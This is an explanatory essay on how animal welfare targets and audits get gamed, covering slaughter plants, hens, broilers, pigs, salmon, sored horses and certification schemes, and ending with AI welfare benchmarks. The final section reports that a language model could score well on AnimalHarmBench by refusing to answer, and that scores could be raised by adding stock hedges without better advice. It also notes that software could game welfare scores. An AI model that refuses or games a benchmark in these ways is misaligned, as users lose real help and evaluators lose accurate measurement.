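Grandin foresaw that if auditors scored only stunning, a plant might cheat by squeezing its cattle so hard that they couldn't move their heads. The vocalisation score guards against this, because a plant has to pass both scores and can't make up for frightened cattle with accurate shooting. In the 1996 survey, 112 of 1,125 cattle vocalised on the way to slaughter, and all but two were reacting to something an observer could see, such as a prod, a slip, a missed shot or the pressure of a restraint. At another plant, 23 per cent of cattle vocalised until staff reduced the pressure of the head holder, after which none did.

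The prod score has worked less well. Grandin wanted workers to move most animals by walking behind them with a flag instead of shocking them with an electric prod, but some workers who wanted a good score beat stubborn animals. A brief shock is better than a beating, which is one reason the limit has stayed at 25 per cent. The industry avoided the worst of Goodhart's law here by not making the limit as strict as possible, but its motives weren't always so good. Pork plants that handle pigs in groups have a stricter limit of 5 per cent, and Grandin says it wasn't lowered to zero partly because some members of the welfare committee came from plants that couldn't manage zero.

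Counting shots could also do harm. A worker who isn't sure the first shot worked may fire a second as a precaution, but he has a reason to hold back if every second shot counts against the plant. Grandin therefore tells auditors to check whether the animal was already unconscious before the second shot. The rule that every animal must be unconscious when hoisted also gives the worker a reason to fire again if he is in doubt.

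### What a plant can pass without

The auditor judges how well a plant carries out its stunning method, but not whether the method is good. This has mattered most for pigs. Many pork plants replaced electric stunning with carbon dioxide, which let workers move pigs in groups instead of forcing them into single file. In 2005, 10 of 28 audited pork plants used prods on 5 per cent of pigs or fewer, compared with 17 of 22 in 2010.

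That is an improvement in handling, but pigs find high concentrations of carbon dioxide very unpleasant, and they gasp and try to escape before they lose consciousness. The audit has no stunning score for gas, and auditors count squeals only until the pigs enter the machine. The plants switched mainly to avoid broken backs and blood-spotted meat, so the audit probably didn't cause the change. Still, anyone who judged the switch by audit scores would see the better handling but miss the distress caused by the gas.

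Audit scores also miss problems that begin on the farm. In Grandin's *2011 Restaurant Animal Welfare and Humane Slaughter Audits*, 33 of 34 beef plants passed on every score. The same report describes a group of about 100 steers that had eaten beta-agonists, which are feed additives that promote growth. On a hot day, four or five of them were panting with their tongues out and about half had sore feet. These problems affect a plant's result only if the animals fall, bellow or refuse to walk.

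### Whether workers behave the same unobserved

An audit usually happens once a year, and workers can see the auditor. Video cameras made it possible to compare workers' behaviour with and without an auditor present. Grandin (2011), in *2010 Restaurant Animal Welfare and Humane Slaughter Audits*, reports that when companies first installed remote video, stunning was as good as it had been during in-person audits, but prod use doubled when workers didn't know the cameras were on.

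In Meat+Poultry's *Video auditing goes mainstream*, Grandin explains why an auditor's presence improves prod use but not stunning. Workers put their prods away when they see an auditor and take them out again when the auditor turns away. They can't improve stunning just for an audit, because a good shot depends on months of maintenance. If anything, stunning looks slightly worse during an audit, since some operators get nervous. Grandin doesn't say how many plants or animals the comparison covered, but it is unusually direct evidence because the plants and the measure stayed the same and only the workers' awareness of an observer changed.

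A plant that would normally fail could easily pass if its workers used prods less during the audit. The beef plant with the highest prod use in 2010 scored 16 per cent, well inside the limit. If its workers used prods twice as often on other days, its usual figure was 32 per cent, a failing score. Some pork plants also passed by slowing the line during the audit, which temporarily reduced falls and prodding.

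Cameras also allow larger samples. Suppose the first shot fails on 7 per cent of a plant's cattle. In a random sample of 100 animals, the plant has about a 29 per cent chance of recording five failures or fewer, and so passing. If auditors score 100 animals a day for 20 days, the chance of an overall failure rate of 5 per cent or less is well below one in a thousand. Arrowsight, a company whose staff watch slaughterhouse video from an office in Alabama, scored 100 cattle a day at large plants and 50 at smaller ones. It emailed the plant when it found a problem.

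*Cameras, auditing programs have helped humane handling* (Halladay, 2017) reports an estimate by Arrowsight's chief executive that plants using the company's service produced 57 per cent of the beef in the United States and Canada by 2017. He also said that most clients met their own handling guidelines at least 95 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure comes from the company selling the service, and the clients wrote the guidelines. There is a stronger case for using outside reviewers. Grandin recalls a plant in the late 1980s that had a camera over its pig-stunning chute and a monitor in the manager's office, but the equipment broke after about two months and nobody fixed it.

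Workers adapt to cameras as well. When Grandin looked at the video from 23 beef plants in 2011, workers at three of them were obviously prodding cattle just outside the picture. In *Can Remote Video Auditing Replace In-Person Auditing of Animal Welfare?*, Grandin predicts that video will reduce the number of visits but not replace them, partly because some large buyers wouldn't trust a plant that nobody visited.

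Software can now monitor animal handling all day. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Observation* (2025) tested a system at a small British cattle plant, using 112 five-minute clips. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of findings shared by the software and a person by the number made by either, so 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was above 0.9 for stunning, prods and falls, but could be as low as 0.5 for "questionable handling", which requires more judgement. The software caught one use of a prod at the edge of the frame that a human evaluator missed. But the researchers chose the clips from footage that the software had already classified, so the test is better evidence of whether people agree with the software's alarms than of how much it misses in a full day.

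### Feather cover on British egg farms

Unlike the slaughterhouse audits, AssureWel, a project of the RSPCA, the Soil Association and the University of Bristol, had no pass mark or severe penalty. From 2011, the two charities' inspectors scored feather loss on 50 hens at each cage-free egg farm the charities certified. Losing feathers to other hens' pecking is painful, and bald hens have trouble keeping warm. The inspectors told each farmer the result and later showed how it compared with other farms.

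Mullan, Szmaragd and colleagues (2016), in *Animal welfare initiatives improve feather cover of cage-free laying hens*, analysed 830 farms in the first year and 743 in the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens with feather loss on head or neck | 31.8% | 20.8% |
| Of all hens, moderate or severe | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Hens with feather loss on back or vent | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Of all hens, moderate or severe | 12.6% | 8.3% |
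| Flocks with trimmed beaks | 79% | 79% |
| Deaths in the farm's previous flock | 7.2% | 9.1% |

The fifth row is the most reassuring. Flocks with trimmed beaks were more likely to have no feather loss on the back, so farmers could have improved that score by trimming more flocks, but they didn't. The improvement also held among the 329 farms that inspectors scored in both years, so it didn't come from a change in membership. Inspectors left the vent out of the back score for the first few months, and adding it later should have made the second year look worse, if it had any effect.

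Deaths rose while plumage improved, but the rise is hard to interpret. Each year's figure is for the flock before the one whose feathers the inspectors scored, so the second-year figure would often have come from a flock kept around the time the scheme began. Mullan and colleagues note that both figures are close to the 8 per cent that other researchers had found on British free-range farms. The rise is not evidence that better plumage caused more deaths, but deaths are the only other welfare outcome in the table, and they don't support a general improvement.

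Mullan and colleagues had no control group, so they can't say what produced the better plumage. At the time, the government was threatening to ban beak trimming, egg companies had started their own monitoring programmes, and the trade press was publishing a lot of advice. About 59 per cent of farmers said they had made changes to improve welfare. Only one kind of change, adding things such as pecking blocks or straw bales to the hen house, was associated with a larger fall in feather loss, and only on the head and neck. The researchers tested many possible links, so this one could be due to chance.

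In a controlled trial of the advice itself, 53 flocks with tailored management plans had less plumage damage than 47 control flocks. In a similar project on lameness, though, dairy herds improved even when researchers only monitored them, so being scored may prompt some farmers to act without any advice.

A pass mark might have put more pressure on farmers, but a sample of 50 hens is too small to apply one fairly. If a fifth of a flock has feather loss, a sample of that size will typically give a figure from 9 to 31 per cent, so a farm could lose its certificate by chance. AssureWel could use a noisy measure because little depended on any one farm's score.

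### Chickens' feet in the Nordic countries

Nordic schemes for broilers (chickens raised for meat) attach more serious consequences to a score. Broilers that live on wet litter get foot sores, and deep ones are painful. Sweden's poultry industry began scoring feet at slaughter in the 1990s, and Denmark and Norway introduced their own schemes. In the Danish version, slaughterhouse staff grade 100 feet from each flock. Each foot with a mild sore adds half a point to the flock's score, and each with a severe sore adds two. A farmer whose flocks score badly gets a warning or advice, and may eventually have to keep fewer birds in the same space.

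Severe foot sores became less common after scoring began in Sweden and Denmark. As with the British hens, the size of the scheme's effect is uncertain, because drinkers, feed and litter materials were changing at the same time and no similar farms went without the scheme. Scoring could plausibly have reduced sores, since the obvious way to prevent them is to keep the litter dry. Dry litter also gives off less ammonia and is better for scratching and dustbathing.

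Farmers can also improve foot scores in a way that helps the birds less, by using a thinner layer of litter. Thin litter is easier to keep dry than deep litter, and Swedish researchers have found fewer foot sores on it, but it gives the birds less to dig in. An inspector would notice this by also measuring litter depth. In Sweden and Norway, farms in the welfare programme may stock birds more densely than farms outside it and can lose that permission if the birds' feet are poor, so excellent scores allow a farmer to crowd the birds. Foot scores also don't measure the chickens' very fast growth, which causes other leg problems.

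### Paying for intact tails in Lower Saxony

The German state of Lower Saxony pays pig farmers for keeping their pigs' tails intact. Bergschmidt (2019), in *Tierwohlmaßnahme des PFEIL-Programms 2014 bis 2020*, evaluated this "curly tail premium", which began in December 2015. Farmers who leave tails undocked get €16.50 per pig, provided that at least 70 per cent of the pigs have intact tails at all times. The payment is large compared with a conventional farm's typical gross margin of about €40 per pig. Farmers must also attend a training course, have a vet examine every batch and collect a few points for good practice.

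The scheme reached 76 farms in its first year and 110 in its second, when it still covered under 1 per cent of the state's fattening pigs. Bergschmidt received usable questionnaires from 59 of the first participants. Of these, 31 had changed nothing to take part, including nine organic farms, where docking was already against the rules. Paying these 31 farms for what they already did may be fair, but it doesn't improve their pigs' welfare.

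The other 28 farms made changes, some of which would help pigs whether or not anyone inspected their tails. They reduced the average group size from 42 pigs to 29, spent nearly three more hours a week watching their animals, and provided extra material to chew. Some gave the pigs more space.

The tail score reflects housing. Of 36 farms with bedding, 31 reported that at least 90 per cent of tails were intact at slaughter, compared with 2 of 18 farms without bedding. Farmers who pay for straw may also be more attentive in other ways, so straw may not explain the whole gap. But the state pays the same for 72 per cent intact tails as for 95 per cent, so it ignores most of the information in the score. Two thirds of the pigs in the survey lived on fully slatted floors, where bedding is impossible.

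Those farms have little reason to rebuild. German experts estimated that meeting a label standard with bedding, more space and an outdoor run costs an extra €23 to €24 per pig, well above the premium, and farmers who took the premium couldn't also claim the state's investment aid. Switching to undocked pigs is also risky. In a separate trial in Lower Saxony, five farms raised 2,511 undocked pigs with close supervision, and on average only 30 per cent still had intact tails at the end. A farmer with that result would have paid for the changes and received no premium. It isn't surprising that the scheme attracted many farms that could already pass.

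Roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the pigs in the survey had damaged tails at slaughter, judging from the ranges that farmers reported. Bergschmidt considers this too many, because a bite is worse for a pig than docking. Whether pigs are better off undocked depends on how much worse a bite is. Suppose a farm has bites on 5 pigs in 100 when it docks and on 15 when it doesn't. Not docking spares 100 pigs a painful cut but leads to 10 more bitten pigs, so the pigs are worse off overall only if a bite is more than ten times as bad as the cut. The survey can't be used to compare bite rates with and without docking in this way, because every farm in it was in the scheme and the farmers supplied the figures themselves.

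Lower Saxony has since added a payment for piglets, which addresses farmers' complaint that tail-biting often starts before fattening. It pays €5 per piglet if 80 per cent of tails are intact and the piglets have constant access to roughage such as hay (Bergschmidt, 2025). This combines a result with a housing rule, so a farm with intact tails but no roughage doesn't qualify. The Food Ethics Council would go further and make intact tails a legal requirement in Britain. It suggests a five-year delay and public money for the transition, so that pigs on intensive farms don't suffer in the meantime. Paying farmers while they learn, and only afterwards for results, would also address the risk that keeps farms with slatted floors out.

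### Sea lice and the wrong salmon

Norway's limits on salmon lice are the clearest case of a target that has hurt the animals it applies to. Salmon lice are parasites that eat a fish's skin and blood. Norwegian farms must keep the average below 0.5 adult female lice per fish, and below 0.2 for several weeks in spring. Since 2017 the government has also used estimates of lice damage to decide whether farms in a region may grow or must shrink.

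These lice limits chiefly protect wild salmon, since an average of 0.5 female lice per fish does very little harm to large farmed salmon. At that level, a farm with a million fish has half a million female lice shedding eggs into water that young wild salmon swim through on their way to the sea. The limit is lower in spring because the young salmon migrate then.

Removing lice can do salmon a great deal of harm. Lice evolved resistance to the usual medicines, so farms turned to physical treatments. Workers crowd the fish together, pump them out of the pen, and either pass them through water at around 30°C for about half a minute or remove the lice with jets or brushes. In experiments, salmon in water that warm thrash and collide with the tank. In 2019, Kathy Overton and colleagues reviewed delousing records from Norwegian farms and found that deaths rose more often after warm-water treatment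 than after the other methods. In the Norwegian Veterinary Institute's annual surveys, fish-health staff regularly rank injuries from delousing among the main threats to farmed salmon.

Some farms instead use cleaner fish, mainly wrasse and lumpfish, which eat lice off the salmon. This spares the salmon the warm water, but a large share of the cleaner fish die in the pens, and the lice count doesn't reflect those deaths.

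The lice count can still be a reasonable proxy for what the government wants from it, since fewer lice on farms should mean fewer lice on wild fish. The target omits the welfare of farmed salmon, like the omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The count fails as a proxy only when a company or a shopper treats a low count as a sign that the farmed fish are doing well. A farm may have few lice because it lies in cold, clean water or because it has treated its fish repeatedly.

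It is also unclear how many deaths the lice limit itself causes, because heavy infestations kill salmon too, and fish that die after treatment were often already ill. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar farms with a looser limit, but loosening it would put wild salmon at risk. Regulators could more easily count treatments and deaths alongside lice. They could then favour farms that keep lice out, for instance with closed pens or barriers around the top few metres of water, where most lice larvae drift.

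### The cheapest way to a better score

The schemes differ more in the cheapest way for a manager to improve the measure than in how carefully people designed it.

| Measure | A cheap way to improve it | Effect on the animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle stunned with one shot | Maintain the gun and the floor | Less pain and fear |
| Electric prod use | Put the prod away during the audit, or hit the animal | None, or worse |
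| Feather loss | Give the hens things to peck | Probably less pecking |
| Foot sores | Keep the litter dry, or spread less of it | Healthier feet, but perhaps less to dig in |
| Intact tails | Enrol pigs that already qualify | None |
| Lice on farmed salmon | Treat more often | Injuries and deaths |

The size of the incentive doesn't explain why some targets led to harm elsewhere and others didn't. Suppliers risked a heavy penalty, losing McDonald's as a customer, while poor feather scores carried no penalty, yet both measures improved without clear signs of harm elsewhere. Lice limits also carry heavy penalties, and they push farms towards treatments that injure fish. A strong incentive makes managers adopt the cheapest remedy sooner, whether or not it harms the animals.

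A second score can block a harmful way of meeting a target if that method makes the second score worse. Squeezing cattle to restrain them makes them bellow, so a limit on vocalisation helps protect them. Beating is already an automatic failure, but a worker who puts away his prod when an auditor is present can also delay a beating until the auditor leaves. Norwegian salmon farms already have to report deaths, and a limit on deaths after delousing would protect the fish in the same way that the vocalisation limit protects cattle.

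## Investigations of concealment: sored horses and certified farms

Some trainers of Tennessee Walking Horses deliberately hurt the horses' front legs, a practice called soring. They burn the skin with irritating chemicals or injure the hoof, and the horse snatches its feet up to escape the pain. Show judges reward this high-stepping gait, known as the "big lick". The US Congress banned sore horses from shows, sales and auctions in 1970, but inspectors still find them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Horse Protection Act* (2026).

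Inspectors enforce the law mainly at shows, because it covers showing, selling and transporting a sore horse but not what happens in a training barn. An inspection takes two or three minutes. The inspector watches the horse walk around two cones, then presses its lower legs to see whether it flinches.

### How the flinch became a target

The National Academies' *A Review of Methods for Detecting Soreness in Horses* (2021) calls pressing the leg the gold standard for finding local pain, and cites research in which the test accurately separated horses in pain from those without it. But the test relies on the flinch that pain causes, so a trainer who can suppress the flinch can get a sore horse past the inspector. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since the trainer knows exactly what the inspector is looking for.

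Some trainers numb the horse's legs before the inspection. Others stage mock inspections and hit the horse whenever it reacts, until it learns that flinching brings worse pain than standing still. In 2012 the Humane Society of the United States released hidden-camera footage of a trainer and his workers soring and beating horses at a Tennessee stable. The trainer pleaded guilty to a federal charge.

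The only reason to beat a horse for flinching is that inspectors look for flinches. Inspections make life worse for a horse beaten this way, as Campbell's law predicts, although they may still protect other horses by deterring soring.

Chemical tests suggest that concealment is common. Government inspectors swab some horses' legs for laboratory testing. In 2018, 144 of 194 horses shown in thick, stacked pads (74 per cent) tested positive for prohibited substances, as did 84 of 111 (76 per cent) in 2019. Among horses in ordinary shoes, 28 of 66 (42 per cent) tested positive in 2018 and 3 of 23 (13 per cent) in 2019.

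A positive swab doesn't prove that a horse was sore, because the rules prohibit every substance except a few lubricants. The industry also blames positive results on contamination from the surroundings. But the inspectors take control swabs of the air, and the National Academies report that most of the substances found in those two years were topical anaesthetics, which don't occur in the environment. A sound horse has little need for an anaesthetic on its legs. However, the inspectors chose shows where they expected positive results, so three quarters is probably too high an estimate for padded horses in general.

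Swab results arrive days after the show, too late to keep a horse out of the ring. The swab therefore deters trainers less than the leg test does, but it also gives them less reason to find ways around it.

### Government and industry inspectors

Most inspectors don't work for the government. The industry trains, licenses and pays them, and the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) sends its own vets to a minority of shows. APHIS's *Horse Protection Amendments* (2024) puts its attendance at about 16 per cent of the events with industry inspectors between the fiscal years 2017 and 2022. The Congressional Research Service gives the range of yearly results for that period:

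| Share of horses breaking the rules | Padded horses | Horses in ordinary shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Industry inspectors alone | 1.5–4.3% | 0.03–0.1% |
| Industry inspectors with APHIS present | 4.0–10.0% | 0.2–0.7% |
| APHIS inspectors | 9.3–39.7% | 0.6–5.4% |

The gap between APHIS and industry inspectors was widest in 2021, when APHIS found violations in about 40 per cent of the padded horses it inspected and industry inspectors working alone found violations in 1.9 per cent.

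Part of the gap may arise because APHIS vets can pick out horses that look hurt and may favour shows with a bad record. The figures also include faulty equipment, scars and banned substances, so they don't mean that 40 per cent of padded horses were sore. The middle row is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of inspector reported more violations when a government vet was there. Either APHIS attended worse shows or industry inspectors were stricter when it was watching, and probably both.

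The National Academies' committee also watched 61 videos of industry inspections. The cones stood too close together, so horses took only three or four steps around one before pivoting towards the other, and some never walked far enough in a straight line. Soreness may show in how a horse walks, so an inspector who barely sees it move depends more heavily on the flinch, which trainers have learned to suppress.

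### What happened when two vets had to agree

Owners and trainers have long complained that the leg test is subjective. In late 2016, after industry objections, APHIS told its vets to press in a fixed pattern, with the pad of the thumb and only hard enough to whiten the thumbnail. When a second vet was present, both had to find pain in exactly the same place and describe the same reaction.

The effect is visible in the number of horses that each group of inspectors found sore before classes at the Tennessee Walking Horse National Celebration, the breed's main show:

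| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APHIS vets | 44 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry inspectors | 17 | 14 | 17 | 27 | 15 | 27 |

The vets' count of sore horses fell because the test had changed. If trainers had stopped soring, the industry's own inspectors should also have found fewer sore horses, but they found slightly more. Anyone who read only the vets' count would have thought the problem was solved.

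Requiring two vets to agree before a horse fails protects sound horses but lets more sore ones compete, as some invented figures show. Suppose each vet detects soreness in 80 per cent of sore horses, and that when both detect it, they record the same spot and reaction half the time. A sore horse then fails 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), compared with 80 per cent under a single vet. If each vet would wrongly fail 5 per cent of sound horses, requiring agreement cuts a sound horse's risk of failing from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 or less. An owner has good reason to want that protection, but about two thirds of sore horses would pass.

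Even so, these figures would only explain a drop from 64 findings to about 26. The lighter touch presumably explains some of the remaining drop. The National Academies say that the lighter touch falls short of normal veterinary practice, and that a horse's response can change between two examinations, partly because repeated pressing can dull pain.

### Who pays the inspector

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general audited the system in 2010 and concluded that it didn't keep sore horses out of shows. The auditors pointed to inspectors' close ties to the industry. They also reported that people at shows intimidated government vets so often that the vets needed armed security or police.

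An industry inspector may be a horse trainer or a farrier. The show's managers pay for the inspections, directly or through an industry organisation that may also supply the judges and promote the event. An inspector who disqualifies many horses annoys the exhibitors whose entries the show depends on, and may not be hired again.

The law makes this worse. Since 1976, managers who appoint a qualified inspector have generally been liable only if they let a horse compete after learning that it is sore. Managers without an inspector can be liable even if they didn't know the horse was sore. Hiring an inspector therefore protects managers legally, and they face the least trouble if that inspector finds nothing.

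An inspector with about a dozen hours of training, who knows most of the exhibitors, has a couple of minutes to decide whether a leg twitched. Giving the exhibitors the benefit of the doubt each time would be enough to produce a low count, even without bribery.

### The law since 2024

In May 2024 APHIS issued a rule to replace the industry's inspectors with people it would train and screen for conflicts of interest. Show managers would still have appointed and paid them, so some conflict of interest would have remained. The rule also banned pads and "action devices", such as ankle chains, on Tennessee Walking Horses and the related racking horses. An inspector can see a chain even if the horse has been trained to stand still.

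The industry sued, and in January 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down much of the rule. It held that the Horse Protection Act doesn't allow a blanket ban on pads and chains. It also held that owners lacked a fair way to contest findings, including those from a new test for skin damage that would have replaced the "scar rule" against horses with signs of past soring. The court let APHIS replace the industry's inspectors. According to *USDA delays implementation of 2024-25 rule*, by the breeders' association TWHBEA, the industry won on everything it had challenged except the inspectors.

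The industry has a reasonable case on procedure. An owner whose horse is wrongly turned away can't get the missed class back, and a scar may outlast the soring that caused it. Walking Horse Report's *Industry Files Comment on USDA Rule* reports that the Celebration, the breeders and the trainers jointly requested a new rule to address due process and scars. The groups also asked the USDA to reconsider abolishing the industry's inspectors. That request is harder to defend, because a right of appeal would protect owners no matter who employs the inspector.

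For now the industry has most of what it wanted. APHIS (2026) told show managers and industry inspectors that the Act gives them primary responsibility for enforcement. APHIS isn't enforcing the scar rule during the 2026 season. Until it sets up an appeal process, it won't tell a show's managers when its own vets find a horse sore, though it can still bring a federal case later. By late August, industry inspectors had examined 25,567 horses in the fiscal year and managers had disqualified 359, or 1.4 per cent. Given the earlier gap between inspectors, that figure is weak evidence of how many were sore.

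On 13 November 2026 the department proposed to withdraw what remained of the 2024 rule and replace it. Ten days later it postponed those parts by another year, to the end of 2027. According to *USDA Delays Remaining Horse-Protection Reforms Until December 2027* (2026), the proposal includes better training and monitoring of third-party inspectors, limits on substances that hide soring, and an immediate appeal at the show. A horse would fail only if two APHIS vets independently agreed.

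Humane World for Animals (formerly the Humane Society of the United States) and its lobbying arm say the USDA plan would hand inspection back to the industry, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Animal welfare groups say USDA plan would weaken horse soring protections* (2026). They say it would also drop the scar rule without replacing it and let a horse found sore return for inspection before a later class. Public comments close on 14 December.

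The requirement for two vets may matter as much as who employs the other inspectors. If the vets need only agree that a horse is in pain, the rule could prevent many mistakes and still catch most sore horses, but if they must again agree on the exact spot, they will probably catch almost none, judging by the Celebration figures. In July APHIS also announced more blood tests and leg swabs, and said it would publish the overall results. If inspectors took the samples from randomly chosen horses, the results would help show whether a low count of sore horses meant less soring or better concealment.

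### RSPCA Assured

Food labels can have a similar conflict of interest. RSPCA Assured, owned by the British animal charity the RSPCA, certifies farms against the charity's welfare standards. Farms pay to be members and companies pay to use the label, so expelling many farms would reduce the scheme's income. But the scheme also needs shoppers to trust the label, which gives it a reason to be strict that a horse show lacks.

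In June 2024 the campaign group Animal Rising published film and photographs from 45 RSPCA Assured farms, some showing dead and dying chickens and injured pigs. The group alleged widespread breaches of the law and called for the RSPCA to close the scheme. The RSPCA commissioned a review, which included unannounced visits to more than 200 member farms. That November the charity reported that the scheme was operating effectively, but promised more unannounced visits and closer oversight. The RSPCA's president, the broadcaster Chris Packham, resigned in December after campaigners released film from slaughterhouses the scheme had certified.

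The film and the review could both be accurate. Suppose 40 of a scheme's 4,000 farms are dreadful. Campaigners who followed tip-offs to all 40 could make a horrifying film without inventing anything. A reviewer who visited 200 farms at random would expect to find two of the 40, with about a 13 per cent chance of finding none, and could honestly report that nearly all the farms were sound.

If campaigners had instead picked 45 farms at random and found dreadful conditions on all of them, they could be fairly confident that conditions were dreadful on more than 90 per cent of the scheme's farms. How they chose the farms therefore matters more than how many they filmed. The review's unannounced visits are better evidence about the typical member, though the RSPCA commissioned the review and had a stake in the result.

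### What undercover film can show

Film is good evidence that something happened. It can also show things an inspection would miss, such as what workers do when they think nobody is watching. Testing the horses' legs could not have shown how the Tennessee stable treated them at home.

Investigators' footage is poor evidence of how often something happens. Investigators tend to film where they have a tip-off or can get in, and they publish the worst few minutes. The footage can also make a problem look rarer than it is, because the worst farms may be the hardest to enter. The slaughterhouse cameras that Grandin described were less biased because they ran all day.

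Viewers also need to know how many deaths are normal. Suppose a shed holds 30,000 meat chickens and 4 per cent die over a 38-day life, which isn't unusual. About 32 birds die on an average day, so anyone who enters before the morning round will probably find bodies. Pictures of those bodies don't show that this farmer neglects the birds more than other farmers do. They may still be a good reason to object to keeping chickens this way, but better inspections wouldn't resolve that objection.

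Campaigners could strengthen their evidence by drawing farms at random from a scheme's membership list, deciding beforehand what to count, and releasing all the footage, but they would often have to trespass to do so. A certification scheme could do the same legally by letting outside researchers choose the farms they visit and publish their findings.

### WelFur and the question of the standard

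The dispute over WelFur is mostly about what its certificate means, and less about whether farms cheat. The European fur industry set up the scheme in 2009 and paid university scientists to develop its assessments for mink and foxes. Assessors visit in different seasons and record things such as injuries, body condition, stereotypies and the animals' reactions to people. These measures are largely animal-based, and a farm that treats its wounded mink should score better than one that doesn't.

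WelFur grades farms against "current practice", which is to keep the animals in small wire cages. A farmer can follow every rule, hide nothing and earn a high grade even though the mink never swim and have little room to run. Campaign groups such as the Fur Free Alliance argue that the certificate makes an unacceptable system look humane. The fur industry replies that WelFur measures the welfare of actual animals and gives farmers a way to improve it.

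WelFur can help a buyer tell a better fur farm from a worse one, but it doesn't show that either farm is good. EFSA concluded in 2025 that most of the serious welfare problems of animals kept for fur can't be prevented or substantially reduced in the current cages. If so, a top grade mainly shows that a farm manages those cages well.

Scores can also be misleading without anyone cheating. The Danish researchers Britt Henriksen and Steen Møller found in 2015 that welfare problems on mink farms increased as the kits approached weaning, so a farm's result depended partly on the date of the visit. A farmer who chose an early date for that reason could game the scheme even if the measurements were accurate.

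### Cheating and honest compliance

The same photograph of a suffering animal can have different causes, which need different remedies.

| | Did anyone break the rules? | Would better inspection help? | Would a stricter standard help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trainer numbs a sore horse | Yes | Yes | Only if inspectors can enforce it |
| A certified farm leaves injured pigs untreated | Yes | Yes | No, the standard already forbids it |
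| A certified farm keeps mink in permitted cages | No | No | Yes |

Campaigners accuse some RSPCA Assured farms of breaking the scheme's standards, but they also object to practices the standards have allowed, such as stunning pigs with carbon dioxide. Unannounced visits can catch farms that break the rules, but they can't resolve whether a charity should endorse carbon dioxide stunning.

A stricter standard can also increase cheating. Suppose a farm that breaks the rules has a 20 per cent chance of losing a contract worth £50,000, an expected loss of £10,000. If complying costs £8,000, an owner who thinks only about money will comply. If the scheme adopts a stricter standard that costs £15,000 to meet, the same owner will cheat unless the chance of getting caught rises above 30 per cent. A scheme that raises its standard therefore has to improve its inspections too.

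The expected loss from soring a horse can be very low. The maximum civil penalty is about $7,000 per violation, and APHIS's database listed only 73 enforcement actions from late 2019 to August 2026. A trainer who puts the chance of paying the full penalty at 1 per cent expects to lose $70 by entering a sored horse. Doubling the fine would raise that to $140, still little compared with the value of a champion. Disqualification is a larger loss, but it happens only if the inspector sees the horse flinch.

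## AI systems given animal welfare measures as objectives

A trainer who knows that inspectors look for flinching can teach a sore horse not to flinch. Software rewarded for improving a welfare score can find the same kind of trick by trial and error, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Developers apply welfare measures to AI in two ways. On farms, where software monitors animals and sometimes controls their surroundings, the measures score the animals' welfare. Researchers also score language models, the systems behind chatbots, on how they treat animals in what they write and do. A model's higher score helps animals only if its answers or actions change what happens to them.

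### What AI measures on farms

Farmers mostly use AI to spot problems early. By 2025, dairy farmers could buy collars and ear tags that record how much a cow moves and chews cud, and cameras that score how she walks. Pig farmers could buy microphones that pick up coughing, and salmon farmers could buy underwater cameras that count lice. Most of these products send an alert, and a person decides what to do.

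No widely sold system appears to run a barn to maximise an overall welfare score, but some equipment acts on narrower measurements. Barn controllers have long adjusted fans and heaters to keep temperature and humidity within limits. In Norwegian salmon pens, a machine made by Stingray finds lice with cameras and kills them with a laser, which spares the fish the crowding and warm water of other treatments.

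There also seems to be no documented case of a deployed system that raised a welfare score while leaving the animals worse off. This is only mildly reassuring, because few farms, if any, have given software such an objective, and a farm that did would notice the failure only if it also tracked a measure the software was not rewarded for improving.

Marian Dawkins argued in 2021 that "smart" farming could either improve or harm animal welfare. She hopes for lifelong health monitoring, care for individual animals and better control of their surroundings. She worries that farms will use the technology to get more out of each animal for less money. She thinks the outcome depends partly on whether designers make welfare a priority in the system's decisions, and that only results from commercial farms can show whether welfare improves.

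Frank Tuyttens, Carla Molento and Said Benaissa were more pessimistic in 2022, when they listed twelve threats to animals from this technology. Some are practical, such as equipment breaking, or software that works on the farms where researchers developed it but may make mistakes on others. Farmers may spend less time with their animals and lose the skill of reading them. Developers may neglect the most meaningful signs of welfare.

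They also list the threat that farms will adapt housing to suit the technology. A camera can follow pigs more easily on a bare, evenly lit floor than in deep straw, so a farm might remove the straw to get cleaner data. A farm might do this even if welfare scores earned no reward, and a reward would add to the temptation.

### How researchers score language models

AnimalHarmBench, the first widely used test of how language models treat animals, appeared in 2025 and soon needed replacing. A model could score well by refusing to answer. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains that the original also penalized answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue animals, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral.

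The second version, since renamed ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. Its 13 criteria include considering the animals' interests, offering less harmful alternatives and admitting uncertainty. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes how another language model gives each answer a pass or a fail on every criterion that applies. An answer that passes two criteria out of three scores 0.67. A later version has 115 questions.

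The judge's verdicts are open to dispute. One model, asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, chose the boar on the grounds that farmers can breed more pigs but an ecosystem can't easily replace a boar. The judge failed it for prejudice. A reader objected that one can disagree with this answer without finding it prejudiced. Another model failed on humility because it said with certainty that clams and oysters have no feelings. A developer could therefore raise the score a little by training a model to add "we can't be certain" to its answers, even if its advice didn't improve.

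In the first results, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter, which criticises such tests, cites an estimate that nearly all scores fall between 0.56 and 0.84, so the 0.07 gap between the two models is a quarter of that range.

The test's makers want it to become a target. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), the group that Brazilek and Tidmarsh belong to, publishes a leaderboard of models and hopes AI companies will compete on it. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, written by the leaderboard's makers, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came first, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had come last. It attributes this to an instruction about harm to animals in the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but the makers didn't test it by removing the instruction.

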